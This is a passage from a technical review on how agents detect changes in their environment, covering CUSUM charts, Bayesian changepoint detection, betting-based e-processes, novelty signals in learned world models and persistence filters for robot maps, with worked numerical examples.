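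| True shift, in standard deviations of noise | Three-sigma rule | CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.69 |

To detect that the wall has moved by one standard deviation, the CUSUM needs about 10 readings and the three-sigma rule about 44, even though the CUSUM raises fewer false alarms. The three-sigma rule detects large shifts faster because a single extreme reading can trigger it, so engineers often run both.

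The same chapter also describes starting the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430. The refinement was designed for a factory process that has just restarted, when a fault is more likely than usual. It also suits a robot returning to a building after a weekend away, when the building is more likely to have changed.

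All these figures assume independent readings, so one lingering visitor can push the sum for a nearer wall past any sensible $h$.

### What rarer false alarms cost

One false alarm in 465 readings is far too many for a sensor that takes ten readings a second. Raising $h$ makes false alarms rarer and detection slower, and there is a limit to how good the exchange can be. Let $\gamma$ be the average number of readings between false alarms. In 1971 Lorden proved that for large $\gamma$ the smallest achievable worst-case delay is approximately

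$$\frac{\log \gamma}{I},$$

where $I$ is the information per observation, as the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. More exactly, $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions of the readings, which is the average log-likelihood gain from one reading after the change. "Worst-case" means that the change comes at the least convenient moment, such as when the sum stands at zero. Moustakides showed in 1986 that the CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly, for every permitted rate of false alarms and not only in the limit, a result that *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) restates.

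The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. A one-sigma shift has $I = 1/2$, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only $\log 10 / 0.5 = 4.6$ readings to the delay. A robot that wants one false alarm per million readings, about two thousand times fewer than in the table, has to wait for about 26 readings instead of 10.

Small shifts take many more readings to detect, because $I$ grows with the square of the shift. If the wall has moved by half a standard deviation, each tenfold reduction in false alarms requires 18 more readings. No algorithm can avoid this, so the agent needs either a better sensor or more readings.

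Both theorems assume that the agent knows the distribution of the readings before and after the change. This is often reasonable for the distribution before the change, which the map and the sensor model supply, but seldom for the one after it, because the agent doesn't know in advance how far a wall, for example, will be moved. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) mentions a long line of work that replaces the unknown new distribution with a running estimate.

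### How long since the last change?

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a different approach, in which the agent estimates at every step how long the present state of affairs has lasted. The agent keeps a probability for each possible value of this duration, called the *run length* $r_t$.

Between one reading and the next, a run can do only two things: it grows by one, or it ends and the run length drops to zero. The probability that it ends is the *hazard rate* $H$. If the gaps between changes follow a distribution $P_{\text{gap}}$, then

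$$H(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{gap}}(\tau)}{\sum_{t \ge \tau} P_{\text{gap}}(t)},$$

which is the chance that a run ends at age $\tau$ given that it has lasted that long. A constant hazard of $1/\lambda$ means that changes come every $\lambda$ readings on average and that an old wall is no likelier to move than a new one. A folding wall that staff open every Monday would need a hazard that peaks once a week.

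The update multiplies the hazard term by how well each run predicted the new reading, and by the run's previous probability. In the notation of *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022),

$$P(r_t, x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r_{t-1}} P(r_t \mid r_{t-1})\; P(x_t \mid r_{t-1}, x^{(r)})\; P(r_{t-1}, x_{1:t-1}),$$

where $x^{(r)}$ stands for the readings that belong to the run. Dividing by the total turns these numbers into probabilities. Each run makes its predictions from its own readings only, so evidence from before a change stops influencing the forecast once the probability has moved to a newer run.

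Go back to the reading of 9.0 m from a wall that the map puts at 10.0 m, with sensor noise of 0.2 m. Let the hazard be one in a thousand, and suppose that after a change the wall could be anywhere in a bell curve of standard deviation 1 m around its old place. The old run gives the reading a probability density of 0.0000074 per metre, and a run that has just begun gives it 0.24. The odds that the wall has moved are therefore

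$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.24}{0.999 \times 0.0000074} \approx 33 \text{ to } 1,$$

or 97%, and the robot's best estimate of the distance is 9.07 m. The ordinary update in the first section gave 9.80 m, since its prior made no allowance for builders. The hazard rate *is* that allowance. (This simple model has no term for passers-by, so it would react in the same way to one of them.)

If the hazard is only one change per million readings, the same 9.0 m reading gives just a 3% probability that the wall has moved. Small shifts still take many readings to detect. After twenty readings that average 10.2 m, a change at the first of them is only about as probable as no change at all, although possible changes at neighbouring readings add to the total probability that the wall has moved. The CUSUM detected such a shift sooner because its $k$ was set for exactly that size, whereas here the robot also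 had to consider shifts of a metre or more. In return, the robot gets a full probability distribution over when the change happened. The method also works when observations aren't single numbers, and *BLAST* (2025) extends it to streams of images.

### Betting against the map

Neither method guarantees that the robot will probably never raise a false alarm. A CUSUM is certain to raise one if it runs long enough, and the Bayesian probabilities are only as accurate as the hazard rate used to compute them. Statisticians use methods based on betting to get a stronger guarantee.

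Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before each reading that the map is wrong. The bets are fair if the map is right, so in that case the gambler can't expect to gain. Write $M_t$ for the gambler's wealth after $t$ readings. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that if nothing has changed,

$$P(\text{there is any } t \text{ with } M_t \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the robot raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The chance that this ever happens by luck is at most 5%, however long the robot watches and however often it checks. If the chance were higher, the gambler could profit on average from fair bets by stopping at 20 units, which is impossible.

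For the wall, one fair bet multiplies the wealth by $e^{z - 0.5}$ at each reading, the likelihood ratio for a one-sigma shift. The wealth reaches 55 at the seventh of the ten readings in the table, and the robot raises its alarm then. An *e-process* generalises this kind of wealth. It is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one under every distribution that counts as "no change", whenever the agent decides to stop.

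The example makes the method look faster than it usually is, because the betting began just as the wall moved. While the wall stays put, the gambler loses steadily. After a hundred readings from an unmoved wall, the wealth is typically about $e^{-50}$, and it takes about a hundred readings from a moved wall to recover the losses. The CUSUM's floor at zero is equivalent to topping the wealth back up to one unit whenever it falls below that. This keeps the delay short, but Ville's inequality does not apply when the wealth is topped up.

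In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) keep the guarantee and avoid most of the losses by dividing the initial unit among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler holds cash until its turn. The shares add up to one, so Ville's inequality still applies. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing, but it starts with a small share, so detection is delayed by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with this kind of guarantee can avoid such growth.

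In the paper's simulations of a one-sigma shift, an earlier betting method had a median delay of 24 readings when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal readings. When the shift came late, the new method detected 90% of shifts within 72 readings, while the earlier one took 245 to detect as many. The difference was similar for an image classifier given 8,000 clean pictures and then corrupted ones, where the median delay was 51 pictures with the new method and 245 with the earlier one.

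The bets so far have assumed bell-curve noise. *Conformal martingales* avoid this assumption by betting on ranks. The agent scores each observation for strangeness, for example by the size of its residual, and calculates what share of the scores so far are at least as large. If the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the noise. The gambler bets that it will fall near 0. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the full procedure, which multiplies the bets together and raises an alarm when the product reaches $1/\alpha$.

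In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to deployed prediction models. After a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes in medical-expenditure data, betting on ranks raised an alarm after about 115 cases on average. A betting test that followed the model's errors directly took around 500. Both tests had a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They also ran a version that guaranteed only an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms, and it took 102, so the stronger guarantee delayed the alarm by only about 13 cases.

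### When the reference moves with the world

Every method above compares new readings with a baseline, and the agent has to decide whether that baseline may change. The partition from the first section, which moves one centimetre a week, shows how updating the baseline can hide a slow change. Suppose the robot visits weekly, its sensor noise is 0.2 m, and after each visit it replaces the position on its map with the midpoint between the old position and the new reading. The map then trails the partition by about 2 cm. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ subtracts an allowance of 10 cm from each residual, so its sum keeps falling back to zero. After a year the partition is 52 cm from where the surveyor found it, and the CUSUM has raised no alarm.

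If a robot instead keeps the original figure, its residuals grow week by week. If we ignore the noise, the same CUSUM raises an alarm on the 24th visit.

The updating robot is arguably better off as far as the partition is concerned, since its map is never far wrong, but nothing alerts it that the building is changing. The evidence is in its updates. Each one moves the map by half of that visit's residual, so the distance between the current map and the original is half the sum of all the residuals. A robot that stores the surveyor's figure alongside its current one can test that distance and still steer by an up-to-date map. The stored figure also protects against someone who deliberately moves things slowly.

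Conformal martingales in their usual form also absorb changes, because each new observation joins the pool that later ones are ranked against. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how the gambler's wealth can start to shrink some time after a change, as the changed data become the "new normal". In their simulations, the martingales reliably caught only sharp changes. The curves for slow drift looked similar whether the drift seriously damaged the model's accuracy or did no harm. When the data had changed before monitoring began, the martingales did not grow, because they had no data from before the change to compare with.

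*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) and Liu and colleagues both keep the reference sample fixed for this reason. But a fixed sample only approximates the true old distribution, so a bettor's winnings could grow from the mismatch even if the world has not changed. Liu and colleagues therefore reduce the payoff of each bet by the sample's margin of error. With 1,000 reference readings and 95% confidence, their simplest margin is about 0.043 in rank, so no constant bet can profit from a shift of less than roughly 0.15 standard deviations, however long the agent watches.

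A fixed reference also causes false alarms when a change is harmless. In one of Prinster and colleagues' experiments, the mix of cases shifted so that the model's prediction intervals contained the true value more often than before, but a standard conformal martingale still raised an alarm. Their system estimates how the inputs have shifted and reweights the old data to match, so it raises an alarm only when reweighting can't account for the new cases. On photographs with slightly altered brightness, the standard method raised an alarm and theirs didn't. When the alteration was severe, theirs did too. But a monitor that adapts to shifts in the inputs has some of the updating robot's weakness, because the agent has to decide in advance which kinds of change don't matter.

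Podkopaev and Ramdas test for a drop in the model's performance rather than for any change in its inputs. Their test raises an alarm when the model's average error since deployment exceeds its original error by more than a chosen tolerance. This suits most agents better, but somebody has to supply the true answers, if only later and for some cases. The average also responds slowly to a recent change. Suppose a model errs on 5% of its first 10,000 cases and on 15% thereafter, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The running average does not pass 10% until after another 10,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a fresh test at every step for this situation, which brings back the weaker guarantee about the average time between false alarms.

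A fixed standard is especially important for models that retrain themselves in use. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) is about classifiers that adjust their weights to each new batch of unlabelled data, which sometimes makes their accuracy silently collapse to near zero. The paper's monitor lets the model change but compares its running error with the original model's error on the original data. Because the new data has no labels, the monitor estimates error from the model's uncertainty, so it can miss a failure if the model grows confident in its mistakes.

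Li checks the judge of a language-model product against another kind of fixed standard, a set of answers that people scored before monitoring began. The current judge rescores one of these answers at regular intervals, and an e-process accumulates evidence of a change in the gap between its scores and the human ones. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so only a change in the judge can shift the gap. When the provider replaced its model with a newer version without notice, the e-process detected the change in all 60 runs. A classical detector related to the CUSUM, calibrated to the same limit on false alarms, caught a real change towards lenient scoring only 8% of the time.

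## Signs of change inside learned world models

The tests described so far assume that an agent can read off what its reference model predicts and how certain the prediction is, such as 10.0 m give or take 5 cm. A learned world model (the learned simulator of the first section) is a neural network with no entry for the wall. If the agent sees through a camera, an *encoder* first compresses each image $x_t$ into a list of numbers, the *latent state* $z_t$, and a *predictor* $f$ then forecasts the next latent state,

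$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

for the action $a_t$. By feeding its predictions back in, the network can imagine a long sequence of events without touching the world. Dreamer, a widely used family of such models, trains the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) entirely on imagined sequences.

A policy trained this way inherits the model's errors. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a maze beside a pool of deadly lava, then made the lava harmless, which opened a shortcut. The agent built on DreamerV2 hadn't found the shortcut after 2.5 million further steps, although it was still learning. Its model kept predicting that lava kills, so the policy never tried crossing it, and the model never received data that would correct the prediction. The agent on the ice grid in the first section was stuck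 in the same way.

### Prediction with and without the image

When the agent does meet the change, the prediction and the new image disagree. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, measure the disagreement inside DreamerV2. At each step the model can compute a probability distribution over the latent state from its summary of the past, $h_t$, alone, or from $h_t$ together with the current image $x_t$. The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Nott and colleagues used for how far data move a belief. For a latent state with separate possible values it is

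$$\text{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{q(z)},$$

with the full distribution as $p$ and the history-only one as $q$.

Nott and colleagues judged its size by simulating data from the prior. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead compare it with other divergences from the same network. Let $h_0$ be an empty history, and write $p$ for the full distribution $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. The agent raises an alarm when

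$$\text{KL}[p \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)] + \text{KL}[p \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)] > \text{KL}[p \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)].$$

The left side adds the effect of removing the image to the effect of removing the history. The right side is the effect of removing both together. In a familiar world, the image mostly confirms what the history predicts, so the model can do without either one but not without both. If the world has changed, the image contradicts the history, and removing either one changes the result a lot.

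Suppose an agent turns a key in a lock. From its history alone, the model gives a 95% probability that the door is now open. An image alone would settle the matter with 99% confidence either way, and with neither source the model is at 50%. If the two sources combine by Bayes' rule, the sums are:

| | Door opens | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| Belief from history and image | 99.9% open | 84% shut |
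| Cost of losing the image | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Cost of losing the history | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Cost of losing both | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Alarm | no | yes |

The right side sets a new threshold at every step, so nobody has to choose one. But this also means an operator can't adjust the threshold to get fewer false alarms in exchange for slower detection.

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in a grid world, four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite, then changed each environment and recorded 300 episodes per change. They compared the KL test with two methods that need tuning. PP-Mare compares the images the model reconstructs before and after it receives the real one. RIQN passes the prediction errors of five networks to a CUSUM test. The table gives some of the average detection delays in steps, with the AUC in brackets. The AUC is the probability that a changed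 case scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Change | KL test | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | under 0.01 (0.99) | 2.3 (0.99) | 2.9 (0.94) |
| Kangaroo: floors swapped | 9.9 (0.79) | 85 (0.28) | 166 (0.54) |
| Boxing: one arm only | 53 (0.71) | 23 (0.61) | 348 (0.51) |
| Cartpole: slight sensor noise | 24 (0.85) | 61 (0.60) | 3.7 (0.99) |
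| Quadruped: less damping in the joints | 90 (0.51) | 49 (0.45) | 94 (0.43) |

The KL test's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rate averaged 28% on the simulated bodies and 31% on Atari, and it reached 68% on Cartpole, so its quick detection there is of little use. But the KL test was no better than chance at detecting changed damping in the quadruped, which alters how the body moves but not how it looks. It can detect some physical changes, since it did well on changed friction for a walking body, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.99.

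The KL test also mistakes unfamiliar things for changes. In one grid world, the agent had always walked from left to right through a door, so seeing the door's far side for the first time triggered a false alarm. In a test where the real change was a goal that no longer worked, the KL test's accuracy was 0.49, but it rose to 0.91 when the agent had trained from both sides of the map. A robot in an unmapped wing of a building has the same problem, but its floor plan shows where the survey ended, whereas a neural network doesn't show which parts of the world it was trained on.

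### Counting broken rules

A world model can also consist of explicit rules. WorldCloner, built by Balloch and colleagues, learns rules that each link a range of states and an action to the effect that follows. For example, one rule might be that unlocking the door while carrying the yellow key opens it. After training, the agent stops learning and watches for violations, in which a rule's conditions hold but its effect doesn't follow. It raises an alarm if the same rule fails $n$ times in a row, or if predictions from the same state fail on more than $n$ consecutive visits.

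Balloch and colleagues set $n = 2$. In his dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), which includes the same system, Balloch explains that he tried several values and found two to be a good compromise between false alarms and missed changes, with an emphasis on not missing any.

Suppose a sticky lock fails one time in ten for no lasting reason, and the agent raises an alarm after $n$ failures in a row. With $n = 1$ it raises a false alarm every 10 attempts on average, with $n = 2$ every 110, and with $n = 3$ every 1,110. If somebody has changed the lock for good, the alarm comes after exactly $n$ attempts, so waiting for a third failure adds only one attempt. But if the lock has developed a fault and now fails half the time, the average wait is 2, 6 or 14 attempts, because a single success sets the count back to zero. A CUSUM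 would keep most of the evidence after a success. Choosing $n = 2$ was reasonable in Balloch's grid worlds, where actions have fixed effects and a correct rule never fails by chance. A physical robot would need a larger $n$, or a method that adds up evidence.

Explicit rules make an alarm easy to interpret, because the broken rule identifies what changed. They are also quick to repair, since a single observation is enough to replace one. Relearning how to act takes far longer. After the door began to need a blue key instead of a yellow one, WorldCloner's policy took about 980,000 steps to recover, compared with 530,000 for DreamerV2 and 2.25 million for an agent with no world model. WorldCloner did find the safe lava, in 83,000 steps, because small random variations in its policy eventually took it there. However, it works from a list of objects, colours and positions that the simulator supplies.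 An agent with only a camera would first have to extract that list from images, and its rules would not detect any change that the list left out.

### Rules that a language model writes

Language models can instead work from text descriptions. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldEvolver, in which a language model predicts what an agent will observe after an action, and the agent may use the prediction to revise its choice. WorldEvolver keeps the weights of both the predictor and the agent fixed and changes the text that the predictor receives. This text includes records of past actions and their outcomes (covered in a later section) and a list of learned rules.

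After each action, the system breaks the predicted and observed text into facts, such as "apple 1, in, fridge 1", so that differences in wording don't count as errors. If the facts differ, a language model writes a rule to correct the mistake. Each rule starts with an evidence score of 1, which rises or falls as later observations support or contradict it, and the predictor receives only rules with a positive score. A stale rule can therefore drop out, but slowly. Each update changes a score by one divided by the number of rules, so with fifty rules, a new rule drops out only after contradictions outnumber supporting observations by fifty.

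WorldEvolver also withholds doubtful predictions from the agent. If the prediction consists of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) $y_1, \dots, y_n$, its confidence is their geometric mean probability,

$$q = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \text{context})\right),$$

and the agent sees the prediction only if $q$ reaches a set threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two sets of text-based tasks, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). With the model Gemma-4-26B, the share of predictions that exactly matched the next observation rose from 3.6% to 52.9% on ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% on ScienceWorld. Most of the gain came from the records of past outcomes. The rules alone reached 7.5% and 2.7%, although adding them to the records raised the ScienceWorld share from 34.7% to 51.6%.

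Better predictions helped the agent much less. With Gemma, success rates were 1.5 to 8 percentage points higher than without a world model. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, they rose in two settings and fell in two, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. Withholding low-confidence predictions helped in all eight settings, by up to 7.5 points, so the agent seems to do better with no prediction than with a bad one.

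These experiments show that a predictor can learn an unfamiliar world from its mistakes, but they don't test how well it would detect changes in a familiar one, because neither environment changed its rules partway through. The confidence filter is the part most likely to fail there. After a hundred examples of a yellow key opening a door, a model will predict the same result with high confidence even if the rule has changed. The average can also hide low confidence in the one word that matters. For example, a prediction of twenty tokens, with nineteen at 99% and one at 10%, still has $q = 0.88$.

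### Uncertainty as an alarm in robots

Robotics researchers have tested similar confidence signals on physical tasks. A common one is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread among the predictions of several networks that learn the same task from different starting points. A wider spread indicates that the training data did less to determine the answer. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses such an ensemble to steer a robot away from situations its world model was not trained on.

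Most of these systems use a *conformal* threshold to decide when a score should trigger an alarm. The robot performs the task successfully a number of times, and the engineer sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of future successful runs should exceed it. This requires no examples of failure, an advantage that *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Shah, Ambrus and colleagues, 2025) stresses. With twenty successful runs, the highest threshold this method can set is the highest score among them, which still allows false alarms on about one successful run in 21.

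The results are respectable:

- *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is also unusually uncertain. This predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a rule that needed only one of the two signs.
- *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) found that a world model's uncertainty distinguished failures from normal runs on a real two-armed robot, fast enough for use during the task.
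- *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) classified 79% of runs correctly on nine simulated household tasks, with thresholds from twenty runs per task. Detection came on average about halfway through the maximum length of a run.

But task failure is an unreliable sign that a world model is out of date, because a robot can drop a cup when the world hasn't changed or succeed by luck when it has. The detection thresholds also depend on the assumption that future normal runs will resemble the calibration runs, which a change in the world may make false. *Foresight* (2026), which detects failures from a world model's predicted latent states, lists this assumption as a limitation.

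### Confident in a changed world

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement among an ensemble of predictors detects a changed world. In their simulation, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and three predictors forecast the result from images compressed by a fixed, pretrained encoder. Khan and Šiljak changed the physics partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change. They expressed the comparison as a ratio, where 1 means the change had no effect.

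| Change | True error in the block's position | Observed residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, prediction error almost tripled, while disagreement within the ensemble fell. An alarm set to go off on 5% of normal runs went off on only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. A change of lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

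The cause is that the predictors use the contents of past frames but ignore motion between them. A slippery floor looks like any other, so only the block's motion from one frame to the next can reveal it. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all motion, the error changed by less than 3%. Using frames from a different scene instead raised it by 6% to 65%. Training did not require the predictors to use motion, because friction never varied and the current frame and action nearly determined the next frame. Adding more networks that also ignore motion would not help. The ensemble was small and only lightly trained, and this is one task, but the published, fully trained version of the model ignored motion too.

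In that experiment the encoder had kept at least some of the evidence, since a separate classifier could recognise the slippery floor from the compressed images with an AUC of 0.77. But *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) shows that an encoder trained for next-step prediction doesn't have to keep any particular physical quantity. It can drop the quantities that matter most for control, where a small disturbance grows, such as the tilt of a balanced pole. If a change affects only a dropped quantity, neither disagreement nor a residual computed from latent states will show it.

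Disagreement is also a less reliable guide to error over long imagined sequences. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started Dreamer-type models from unfamiliar states in four control tasks and ran them for fifty imagined steps. Disagreement began high, as it should, then fell quickly to normal levels while the error in the body's predicted position grew. The imagined sequences had drifted towards situations that were common in training, where all the networks agree. The models also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Khan and Šiljak, who used a different type of model, didn't see disagreement fall in this way, but its rank correlation with the true error dropped from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

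The observed residual did better in their table, and Cao and Bansal (2026) found the same with a simulated car in *When World Models Lie*. In one zone, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Ensemble uncertainty stayed low there, while the distance between predicted and observed latent states, $\lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$, rose as soon as the car entered. The KL test of Zollicoffer and colleagues is similar to these residuals because it also compares a prediction with an observation. The residual is therefore the better signal for detecting a stale model, although it comes one step too late to prevent the first mistake. Ensemble disagreement is available before the robot acts, but it mostly measures whether the inputs are familiar.

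Residuals can also cause false alarms. The KL test reacted at once when the cars in Freeway changed colour, which Zollicoffer and colleagues count as a success because their definition of novelty includes appearance. For an agent whose task depends only on how the cars move, the same reaction would be a false alarm.

One way to separate the two kinds of change is to estimate the physics directly. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) infers the parameters of a robot's dynamics and measures how far they are from their normal values. It also tracks the prediction error, divided by the model's uncertainty estimate. If the model adapted to new dynamics, this error would stay small and the change would be missed, as happened with the updating robot and the creeping partition. AWARE therefore calculates the error from predictions that assume normal dynamics.

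## How belief in an unobserved fact should fade

All the tests so far need an observation. Suppose a robot saw a mug on the kitchen table on Monday and has worked elsewhere since. It has no residual to test, but it should be less sure on Wednesday than on Monday that the mug is on the table, because people move mugs. The size of the drop in confidence depends on how long mugs tend to stay where they are.

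*Probabilistic Causal Reasoning* (Dean and Kanazawa, 2013; first published in 1988) uses the term "reasoning about persistence" for judging whether a proposition that was once true is still true. Much recent work on robot maps builds on the *persistence filter*, which Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016) introduced in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*. The filter uses methods from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure.

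### The persistence filter

The filter needs a *survival prior*, which gives the probability $S(t)$ that an object stays in place for longer than $t$. It also needs the probability $P_M$ that the robot's object detector misses an object that is there, and the probability $P_F$ that it reports one that isn't.

Let the robot look at times $t_1, \dots, t_N$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the detector reports the object and 0 if it doesn't. If the object leaves at time $T$, the probability of these results is

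$$L(T) = \prod_{t_i \le T} P_M^{\,1-y_i}(1-P_M)^{y_i} \prod_{t_i > T} P_F^{\,y_i}(1-P_F)^{1-y_i}.$$

The first product covers the looks before the object left, and the second covers those after. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the object is still there at any time $t$ from the last look onwards:

$$P(\text{present at } t \mid y_1,\dots,y_N) = \frac{L(t_N)\,S(t)}{\sum_{i=0}^{N} L(t_i)\,[S(t_i) - S(t_{i+1})]}, \qquad t_0 = 0,\; t_{N+1} = \infty.$$

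The denominator is a sum rather than an integral because the exact time of departure between two looks does not affect the detector's output. Rosen and colleagues show how to update the sum at each look with a small, fixed amount of computation, however long the history.

Let the mug's mean stay be two days, with $S(t) = e^{-t/2}$ for $t$ in days, and let $P_M = 0.2$ and $P_F = 0.01$. After a day without a look, the probability that the mug is still there is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. If the robot then looks and doesn't find it, the probability falls to

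$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.607}{0.2 \times 0.607 + 0.99 \times 0.393} = 0.24.$$

After a second failed look a day later, there are three possible histories.

| When the mug left | Prior probability | Probability of two failed looks | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first look | 0.393 | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.980 | 86% |
| Between the looks | 0.239 | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 | 11% |
| It is still there | 0.368 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.040 | 3% |

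The robot has to record each visit correctly for this to work. A *hit* on the first day would have raised the 61% to 99%, and a *miss* lowers it to 24%. But if a cereal box blocked the robot's view of the table, the visit provides *no evidence*, and the figure should stay at 61%.

Even a genuine miss can be weaker evidence than the formula implies. If the robot looks again a minute after the first miss and fails again, the filter lowers the probability from 24% to 6% because it assumes the two failures are independent. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) warns that repeated measurements may be correlated, since poor light that spoiled one look will probably spoil the next. *Beyond the Remembered World* (2026) describes a navigation system that guards against this by counting another look as new evidence only if it comes from a new viewpoint or the world has had time to change.

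### Which survival prior?

The choice of $S(t)$ is easiest to think about through the hazard rate $\lambda(t)$, the continuous version of the one in Bayesian changepoint detection:

$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(u)\,du\right).$$

The mug has a constant hazard $\lambda$ of one half per day, so the probability that it is still there has a half-life of $\ln 2/\lambda$, or 1.4 days. But a constant hazard ignores how long the mug has already stood there, which is often a mistake. Rosen and colleagues suggest a hazard that starts high and then drops, because something that hasn't moved for a long time is probably part of the building. For an office that closes at night, they suggest a hazard that alternates between high and zero.

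For an agent that doesn't know the rate, they derive a general-purpose prior by spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the rate, between a lower bound $\lambda_l$ and an upper bound $\lambda_u$. The result is

$$S(t) = \frac{E_1(\lambda_l t) - E_1(\lambda_u t)}{\ln(\lambda_u/\lambda_l)}, \qquad E_1(x) = \int_1^\infty \frac{e^{-xu}}{u}\,du.$$

Suppose an object's mean stay could be anything from one day to a thousand. A newly seen object has a 12% chance of leaving within a day, but one that has already stayed 30 days has only a 1% chance of leaving within the next day.

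Rosen and colleagues compared the filter in simulation with a robot that relies only on its latest observation. The filter made better decisions about which objects to delete, even with the general-purpose prior. But with that prior, the filter's beliefs were on average less accurate than the simple robot's when the detector rarely erred and visits were rare. Fading makes beliefs less accurate while an object stays put, because the robot loses confidence in something that is still true.

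### Objects that come back

*Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) lists three limits of the persistence filter. The filter uses only one hypothesis about how long an object stays, treats an object that has left as gone for good, and needs its parameters supplied in advance.

The second limit is the most serious. Suppose the robot checks the table once a day, fails to detect the mug for ten days, and then detects it every day because somebody has put it back. After five detections, the filter still gives only a 31% probability that the mug is there, though a sixth raises it to 95%. The model doesn't allow for the mug being put back, so the mug can be there now only if it was there all along and the detector failed ten times in a row.

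Perpetua adds the *emergence filter*, a mirror image of the persistence filter in which the unknown is how long an absent object takes to reappear. The system starts with the persistence filter, switches to the emergence filter when the probability of presence falls below 5%, and switches back when it rises above 95%. For the mug, it would switch to the emergence filter after the second miss. If absences also last two days on average, the first hit after the mug's return raises the probability of presence to 99%.

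Perpetua handles the other two limits by giving each filter several possible patterns (some cars may stay in a parking space for ten minutes and others all day) and using the one that best fits recent observations. It learns the patterns from past observations by expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating when the changes happened and re-estimating the rates.

In a simulated room where four of eight landmarks appeared and disappeared, Perpetua's probabilities were off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.125 for the persistence filter. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues had also given the persistence filter several patterns and learned rates, so the difference must come mainly from how the two systems handle landmarks that return. They also tested both on photographs of a car park with 28 spaces. Perpetua's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on occupied and empty spaces,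 was 82%, while the persistence filter's was 51%, about what guessing would achieve. But an existing variant of the filter that gives priority to the latest observation reached 81%, so a much simpler change gives most of the improvement in this test. In a second view of the car park, methods that forecast from daily and weekly rhythms beat all the filters at predicting more than ten hours ahead.

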